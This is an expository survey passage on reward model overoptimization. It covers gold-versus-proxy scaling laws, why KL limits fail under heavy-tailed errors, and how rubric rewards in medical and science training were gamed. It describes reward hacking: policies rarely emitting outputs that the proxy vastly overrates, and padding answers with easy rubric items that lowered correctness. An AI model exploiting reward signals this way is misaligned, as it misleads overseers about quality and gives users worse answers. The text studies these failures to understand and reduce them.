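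## Learned reward models pushed until quality falls

How soon a policy begins to exploit its reward model's errors depends on how strongly it is optimized. To measure this, researchers need the true reward of a huge number of outputs, including odd ones that only a heavily optimized policy would produce. Many studies therefore use a second model in place of human raters, as Razin and colleagues did with ArmoRM.

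### A model in place of the annotators

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the experimental setup that later studies still follow. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, built for InstructGPT, as the source of the true reward and called it the gold model. They scored both answers in 100,000 pairs with this model and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the winner. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model. Because gold scores cost almost nothing to obtain, they could track the true reward throughout optimization.

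The design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. It may also miss some of the first gap, since two reward models built the same way can share mistakes.

### The rise and the fall

Under both optimizers, the gold score typically rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gain in gold score:

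$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

$\alpha$ reflects the gain from early optimization, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Each of the two curves has its own coefficients. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment up to $n=60{,}000$.

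According to the formulas, best-of-n peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The fall is slow as $n$ increases because KL divergence grows only with $\log n$. If the peak came at $n=100$, the gain would vanish at about $n=5$ million. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain after about 2,700.

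Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and the change with size was smooth enough to predict. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ barely depended on the proxy's size, so a larger proxy helped mainly by reducing the fall in quality. The amount of data also mattered, but its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't.

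Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but didn't change the score at any given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on the training settings.

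However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimizers. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The problem remains with newer optimizers. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the gold score peaked at 1.20 under PPO and 1.27 under GRPO. They also tried two ways of allowing for errors in the proxy. Standard robust optimization scores a policy by its reward under the worst reward function reasonably close to the proxy. The gold score then peaked at only 0.79, so this much caution did more harm than good. Their own method scores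 a policy by its regret, the gap in reward between it and the best policy for the same plausible reward function. In practice, this adds a bonus for answers with a high proxy score but a low probability. With this method, the gold score peaked at 1.43.

### How much M comparisons are worth

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. The model has a large collection of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers relevant. The developer has $M$ comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$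 from a starting policy that ignores rewards. The expected gain in true reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Performance therefore grows roughly as the square root of $\log M$ or $K$, whichever is smaller. The proof treats the two limits separately.

The limit from $K$ follows from a standard inequality, which holds for any quantity $f$ and any two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

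$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$$

Let $P$ come from the optimized policy and $Q$ from the starting policy, and let $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the chosen answer's true reward and $t$ is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to rewards, so under $Q$ the reward is normally distributed and the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

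The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ comes from counting answers. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The gain can't exceed the average of $Z$, the largest lead $R_i-\mu$ among the compared answers that are relevant to the prompt (or zero if none has a positive lead). There are on average at most $2pM$ such answers. Replacing the maximum with a sum gives

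$$t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]\le\log\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]\le\log(1+2pM)+\tfrac12(t\sigma)^2$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Neither argument involves a reward model, so the ceiling applies to every way of using the comparisons.

Suppose $p=1$ and $K$ is large enough not to matter. With 600 comparisons the ceiling is $\sqrt{2\log 1{,}201}\approx3.8$ standard deviations, and with 300,000 it is $\sqrt{2\log 600{,}001}\approx5.2$. So 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%. Raising it by one more standard deviation would take nearly 300 times as many comparisons.

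Aouad and colleagues also show how to come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling when $M$ and $K$ are large. They pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compare every pair, and choose the best relevant one. With noise-free labels and $p=1$, this method would gain about 2.1 standard deviations from 600 comparisons and 3.2 from 300,000. With noisy labels, the gain grows in the same way, but the guarantee for small budgets is weaker.

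### The test with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. Another Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The smallest training set covered two prompts (600 comparisons) and the largest covered all 1,000 (300,000 comparisons). They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

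They fitted the heights of these peaks with curves of the form $a+b\,f(M)$, using ten training-set sizes for each proxy size. For the smallest proxy, $f=\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Across the three proxy sizes, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99%. Replacing best-of-n with the exponential tilt barely changed the results. In a separate test with noise that changed a third of the labels, the curve still explained about 95 to 96%.

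The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is strong, but it is weaker for the square root specifically, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ are almost proportional over this range when the fit has a free intercept. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well (99.0%), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. Statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels were noise-free.

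The experiment also tests the shape of the curve rather than the ceiling. Taken literally, the theory allows no gain on the new prompts, since none of their answers appeared in a comparison. The proxies could gain only by generalizing from other prompts, which the theory represents very crudely, through $p$. The model's normal distribution was also only approximate. On the four prompts the researchers examined, gold scores were skewed toward low values.

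Best-of-8,192 also has a KL divergence of at most about 8, which in theory limits the gain to 4.0 standard deviations. With $p=1$, this limit would set the ceiling beyond about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would not raise it. But the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. The figures of 3.8 and 5.2 are therefore ceilings for an ideal case, not predictions for these proxies.

### How hard to optimize a given signal

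Aouad and colleagues recommend setting $K$ near $\log(pM)$. A smaller $K$ leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger $K$ risks overoptimization. With ten times as many comparisons, the recommended $K$ rises by only $\log 10\approx2.3$. In best-of-n, KL divergence is close to $\log n-1$, so $n$ can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The rule can be used to scale the budget but not to set its starting value, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget would be a KL divergence of 12.6 if $p$ were 1, but only 8.0 if $p$ were 0.01. A developer would have to find the peak for one dataset by measuring true quality, and could then use the rule to adjust the budget for larger datasets. The published fits cover the peaks' heights but not where they occur, so this advice has less support than the curve.

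The theorem also doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. In the construction that approaches the ceiling, each answer's proxy score is its expected true reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy is calibrated, so optimizing it too hard would waste effort but wouldn't lower the true reward. The decline must come from proxies whose scores aren't expected true rewards, and it depends on the kind of errors in those scores.

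### Light and heavy tails

Gao and colleagues began with the simplest kind of error, a proxy that equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

When true quality and noise have equal variances, half of every rise in the score is real improvement and half is noise. The score overstates the improvement, but higher scores still mean better answers, so this kind of error can't explain a decline in quality.

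Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied other error distributions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ax}$. Financial returns are an example. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. If the error is independent but heavy-tailed, with a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, outputs with extremely high scores are on average no better than ordinary ones.

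This happens because an extreme score can come from either a very good answer or a very large error. The next table shows the average true reward of answers with a given proxy score. True rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy adds independent error from one of three distributions, each with a scale of 1.

| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
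|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With normal error, very large errors are so rare that a high score must come partly from a good answer. With Laplace error, which has an exponential tail, each further point of error reduces the probability by the same factor, so the average quality levels off. With Student's t error, which has a heavy tail, a large error is almost as likely as a slightly larger one, so the score no longer carries information about the answer. Up to a score of about 3, the three columns are similar enough that a small test could easily miss the difference.

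In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this result for true rewards with an upper limit. As scores become extreme, the average true reward approaches the highest possible value if the error is normally distributed, a plateau if it follows a Laplace distribution, and the average of unselected answers if it is heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, best-of-n must eventually lose any gains it made at smaller $n$.

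### Why a KL limit may not help

A KL limit is supposed to keep the policy where the proxy is reliable. Let $h(y)$ be the size of the proxy's error on output $y$. As Wang and colleagues point out, the inequality from the proof above gives, for any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

If the errors are light-tailed, the last term is finite for some $\lambda$, so limiting KL divergence also limits the average error. If they are heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite for every $\lambda$, and the inequality puts no bound on the average error.

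No better inequality could make the KL limit work, because Kwa and colleagues construct policies that get around it. These policies shift a small probability, $10/t$, onto outputs that score above a threshold $t$. This raises the average score by at least 10, however large $t$ is. The table shows the KL divergence this shift requires for three score distributions of similar width. In the power-law distribution, the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$.

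| Threshold | Probability above it after the shift | Normal scores | Exponential scores | Power-law scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 500 | 9.7 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 5,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.0003 |

In the power-law column, the policy achieves the same gain or more, with almost no change from the original policy, by very rarely producing outputs that the reward model vastly overrates. Its other outputs stay the same, so the average true reward barely changes if the true reward is light-tailed. This construction does not require error and true reward to be independent. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues note that they are only one family among many high-scoring policies.

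Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting a different quantity, the Rényi divergence. For order 2, it is

$$D_2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2\right]$$

$D_2$ squares the ratio, so it becomes large when a one-in-a-billion output becomes a one-in-a-hundred output. For the three power-law shifts in the table, $D_2$ rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 18.4, while KL divergence falls toward zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average score can rise by at most $\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1}$ times the score's standard deviation under the starting policy, so limiting $D_2$ limits the increase for any score with a finite variance under that policy.

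Best-of-n stays within such a limit automatically because it multiplies an output's probability by at most $n$, which keeps $D_2$ at or below $\log n$. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold scores closer together than a KL penalty did. But these limits only restrain the proxy score, so they can't make the true reward rise if high scores come mostly from error.

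### What recalibration does to the top

The table of average true rewards can also be used to recalibrate a proxy, by replacing each score with the average true reward at that score. With Laplace error, scores of 4, 10 and 100 all become 1.00. The top of the scale becomes flat because the differences there were differences in error. With Student's t error, a score of 10 becomes 0.41 and a score of 3 becomes 1.00, so the answer that scored 3 now ranks higher. With normal error, recalibration halves every score and leaves the order unchanged.

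A recalibrated signal is therefore less sharp, and in the two flattened cases it never exceeds about 1.0. Selecting on it can't cause overoptimization, because of the identity for calibrated signals. The original heavy-tailed proxy could reach an arbitrarily high average score while the true reward stayed near zero.

Common forms of recalibration are too weak for this. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies to fit the gold model's preference probabilities and noted that this had no effect on best-of-n. Gui and colleagues stress that the same holds for every strictly increasing adjustment. Under Student's t error, a fit that allows ties but no reversals would give all answers scoring above about 3 the same value, so best-of-n would choose among them at random. That stops the decline but discards the remaining information in those scores.

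Labels on randomly chosen answers would also provide little information about the top of the scale. In the Student's t example, only about one answer in 900 scores above 10.

A cruder remedy is to cap the reward. Researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1. A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues warn that capping causes errors when the true reward has extreme values. For example, a trading agent would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if both exceeded the cap.

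### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues studied two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed. So were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with very high Starling scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would need a KL divergence of about 13 and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. Both models therefore looked light-tailed, although the search can't rule out rarer and more extreme sequences.

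Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, in which case more optimization should keep helping, according to the theorem. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true rewards aren't independent. They give an example in which the proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward and the error is normally distributed, but only mediocre answers have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, so extreme selection gains nothing.

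Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a similar case for answers that are either correct or wrong. Correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n at first improves and later gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when $n$ is roughly $n^\star$, where

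$$\log n^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Suppose correct answers lead by 1 point on average and have a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of wrong answers | Correct answer scores higher in a pair | Approximate $n^\star$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | $5\times10^{21}$ |
| 1.25 | 73% | 3,000 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 7 |

A reward model that is safe at any practical $n$ and one that fails almost immediately differ by four points of ranking accuracy. The formula gives only a rough estimate of where the decline begins, but none of the three cases involves a heavy tail.

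Newer measurements fit this picture better than the heavy-tailed one. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the reward scores separately for 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But their scores run from 0 to 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1, which is a different property from the one in Kwa's theorem. They also found that true reward often fell as $n$ rose toward 1,024, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions as well as general instructions.

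Gui and colleagues measured whether the highest-scoring answers are correct more often than average. They tested 13 reward models on five public sets of questions, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was correct at least as often as the average. The six failures were all on the same set of programming problems. One of the models that failed was Starling-7B, from the family that had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. The program it scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program picked at random.

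Gui and colleagues also tested how well different statistics predicted where a lower $n$ would help on fresh data. Ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well as their own measure of the top answers. The spread of the top scores alone predicted it worse than guessing, which suggests that the shape of a score distribution is a poor warning sign without true labels. For the six failing combinations, limiting $n$ raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points.

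Testing best-of-n up to some $n$ doesn't show that a larger $n$ is safe. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors with a very heavy tail caused a decline before $n=512$ at every strength of correlation between proxy and true reward. Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, which are hard to tell from normal errors, caused no decline by that point, but in theory best-of-n must eventually lose its gains with them too.

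## Errors among the best answers: rubric rewards

Strong optimization concentrates a policy on the highest-scoring answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much different ranking mistakes harm the policy when this happens. They then tried to prevent the most harmful mistakes with rubrics, which are checklists that a language model uses to grade answers.

### Which mistakes survive strong optimization

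The calculation assumes that the true reward $r^*$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the starting policy. This holds automatically if $r^*$ is an answer's win rate, the chance that it beats a random answer from that policy. Every answer with true reward $r^*$ gets the proxy score $f(r^*)$, where $f$ rearranges the answers but leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. After the exponential tilt, the average true reward is

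$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r^*]=\frac1Z\int_0^1 g(s)\,e^{s/\beta}\,ds,\qquad Z=\int_0^1 e^{s/\beta}\,ds$$

Here $g$ is the inverse of $f$, so $g(s)$ is the true reward of the answers that score $s$. Scores are uniform at the start, so the tilt gives a score of $s$ the weight $e^{s/\beta}$, and $Z$ is the total weight. The KL divergence depends on $\beta$ but not on $f$, and the starting reward variance is always 1/12, so all these signals are equally sharp, move the policy equally far, and differ only in which answers they misrank.

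As β approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to scores close to 1, so the average true reward approaches $g(1)$. If the proxy reverses the order of the best fraction $c$ of answers, an answer with a true reward of only $1-c$ gets the top score, and the average approaches $1-c$. If the proxy reverses the worst fraction instead, the best answer keeps the top score and the average approaches 1. The table shows the average true reward for these two cases, an undistorted signal, and a signal that moves the worst 1% of answers to the top.

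| Signal | Pairs in the right order | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 100% | 0.657 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Best tenth reversed | 99% | 0.656 | 0.890 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.910 | 0.90 |
| Worst nine-tenths reversed | 19% | 0.454 | 0.642 | 0.842 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Worst 1% moved to the top | 98% | 0.644 | 0.815 | 0.779 | 0.597 | 0.368 | 0.01 |
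| *KL divergence* | | 0.15 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.91 | 3.61 | |

The signal that gets 81% of pairs wrong eventually does as well as a perfect one, while the signal that gets only 1% wrong peaks at about 0.925 and then declines. Errors lower on the scale do matter when optimization is weak: at β = 0.5, reversing the order of the worst nine-tenths of answers lowers the policy's average below its starting value of 0.5.

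Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking high-quality answers correctly is enough to guide training. The second claim needs a condition, because the last signal in the table ranks the best answers correctly against one another but places bad ones above them, and quality collapses. The ranking has to be correct among the answers with the highest scores, whatever their true quality.

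Rubrics often give many good answers the same score. If a signal scored all the answers in the best tenth equally, the policy would learn to produce all of them, with an average true reward of 0.95. A tie at the top therefore lowers the true reward half as much as a reversal does, and far less than giving a bad answer full marks.

### Separating two great answers

A rubric for a prompt is a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights $w_i$ that add up to $W$. Let $v_i(y)$ be 1 if a checking model finds that answer $y$ meets criterion $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

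$$r(y)=\frac1W\sum_i w_i\,v_i(y)$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a rubric reward with a single criterion, such as matching the known answer to a mathematics problem, is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Adding criteria extends the method to questions that have no single correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem of ties with a medical question about a girl who has pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right diagnosis, a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes. Under a rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the question alone, each answer scored 18 out of 20.

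To break the tie, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 the rubric and both answers and asked it to revise the rubric to distinguish between high-quality answers. The new version included a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only the first answer did, and it now won by 25 points to 22, out of a possible 27.

That margin depends on the checker getting every criterion right. The first answer received four points for covering the pain near the eye and any effect on other cranial nerves, but the version printed in the paper, which may be shortened, mentions neither. Without those points, it would have lost by 21 to 22.

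The full procedure repeats this step with a pool of answers. In each round, the current rubric scores the whole pool, and GPT-4.1 revises the rubric to separate the two highest-scoring answers. The answers come from stronger models because the policy in training rarely produces excellent ones.

An ordinary reward model can also learn from such answers, but it may pick up their style instead of their substance. Zhang and colleagues trained one on health questions, using GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of the starting policy's answers. Adding 5,000 pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the trained policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, but its score on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, stayed at 0.30. The comparison covers only small datasets, and Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have trained good reward models on far more data of this kind.

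### Training with refined rubrics

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool from 16 models. The last two columns give the share of pairs on which the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference, first for Qwen3-8B's answers and then for the weaker base model's.

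| Answers used to refine the rubric | General win rate | Health win rate | HealthBench | Accuracy, stronger answers | Accuracy, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

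Refining the rubric helped, and refining it with great answers helped more than with good ones. The unrefined rubric was a weak reward. Training the model only to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave win rates of 35.9% on general prompts and 25.8% on health prompts.

In longer runs on health and finance questions, policies trained on the initial rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly in both win rate and benchmark score. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer but also began to decline late in training, which is the usual overoptimization pattern with a later peak.

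The accuracy columns fit the theory less closely. Great pairs improved accuracy mainly on the stronger answers, but the most successful rubric was slightly less accurate there than the one refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The test also counted ties as errors, which is how accuracy could fall below 50%. So the improvement from 40.3% to about 49% could come from fewer ties, fewer reversals or both, and under the theorem a reversal counts twice as much as a tie.

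GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers. Zhang and colleagues chose the same model for both so that disagreement between writer and judge wouldn't affect the comparison between rubrics. The win rates therefore measure success by GPT-4.1's standards. If GPT-4.1 overvalues thorough-looking answers, both the rubrics and the judge will favor them. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote those criteria, although HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics.

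### Checklists that reward saying more

Some of the same researchers later found that policies can exploit rubrics even when the checker is good. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset designed to be "highly discriminative", with an average of over 30 criteria per medical question. RubricHub scores clearly separate weaker models from stronger ones.

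With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, much of the apparent progress was false. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models regrade the criteria that the checker newly marked as satisfied. By the end of training, all three rejected 65% of these new credits in medicine (by weight), up from 39% at the first checkpoint. Often the answer had met only one part of a multi-part criterion. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

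However, the stronger checker did not solve the problem. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

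The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy's success on the first kind rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but its success on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the policy with a different balance of criteria.

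These results also weaken the case for using HealthBench as an independent check, because 76.1% of its weight rewards inclusion too. Training with the stronger checker raised the policy's HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.316, but judges without a rubric rated the trained policy slightly worse overall than the original on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points out of seven. The health gains that Zhang and colleagues report may therefore come partly from the same padding.

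### How the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the failure to the weighted sum. In the paper's experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics and tested on HealthBench. Coverage, the score on the detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This is a separate score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

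The paper shows that the incentive was present before training, when the reward signal was sharp but separated answers by the wrong feature. When the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases were edited and rescored, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase changed it.

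A weighted sum lets a policy make up for a missed diagnosis with several easy reminders. The proposed method, ProRubric, puts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the policy meets criterion $i$. If these chances are independent, raising $p_i$ increases the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{W}\ \text{ in a sum},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_{\text{group}}}{W}\prod_{j\ne i}p_j\ \text{ in a group}$$

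where $W$ is the total weight and the product covers the other criteria in the group. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria. In a sum, each is worth 0.05 whatever else the answer contains. In groups of four, a criterion is worth only 0.005 if the policy meets each of the other three 30% of the time, but 0.17 if it meets each of them 95% of the time. Isolated easy points become nearly worthless. The change resembles replacing partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward.

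| Medical reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric also rewrites each group of criteria as one description and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. But most of the improvement came from combining the original criteria differently. Shortening the answers by 42% made little difference. Merging all the criteria into one group preserved appropriateness, but about two-thirds of GRPO's groups of sampled answers then had identical rewards and provided no gradient.

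The paper concludes that whether optimizing a rubric helps depends largely on the method of aggregation. Its results support a weaker claim, since the best alternative recovered only about 40% of the lost appropriateness and every trained policy in the table remained far below the untrained model. The effect also varied by subject. In science, regrouping the original criteria helped little, and in writing, the ordinary weighted sum improved appropriateness by 16 points.

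### When finer distinctions help

Refining a rubric to separate great answers adds criteria where the policy's answers have become similar. Once every answer in a group meets the basic criteria, GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the one criterion that still varies determines nearly the whole update. If a stock phrase can satisfy that criterion, GRPO trains the policy to use the phrase.

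In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested POW3R, a method that shifts weight toward the criteria that best separate a group's answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and used a stronger judge to measure true quality on HealthBench's hardest questions. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, after quality had peaked. The last column is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

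| Weighting of criteria | Quality | Wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| More weight on separating criteria (POW3R) | 27.0% | 42.2% |
| Random half dropped at each step | 30.1% | 37.2% |

Concentrating on the sharpest criteria gave the worst result, and randomly ignoring half the criteria gave the best. The three runs' best checkpoints were almost equally good, so the differences came from how quickly quality declined afterward. Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R puts the most pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. They ran each condition only once, and the gap between POW3R and fixed weights is small.

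Finer scoring can still be useful. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a method from educational testing that considers which criteria an answer meets as well as how many, so two answers with the same total can get different rewards. The method produced fewer ties than plain totals and did better than ordinary GRPO on criteria that the starting policy often missed. But the medical experiments showed that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee a better answer.

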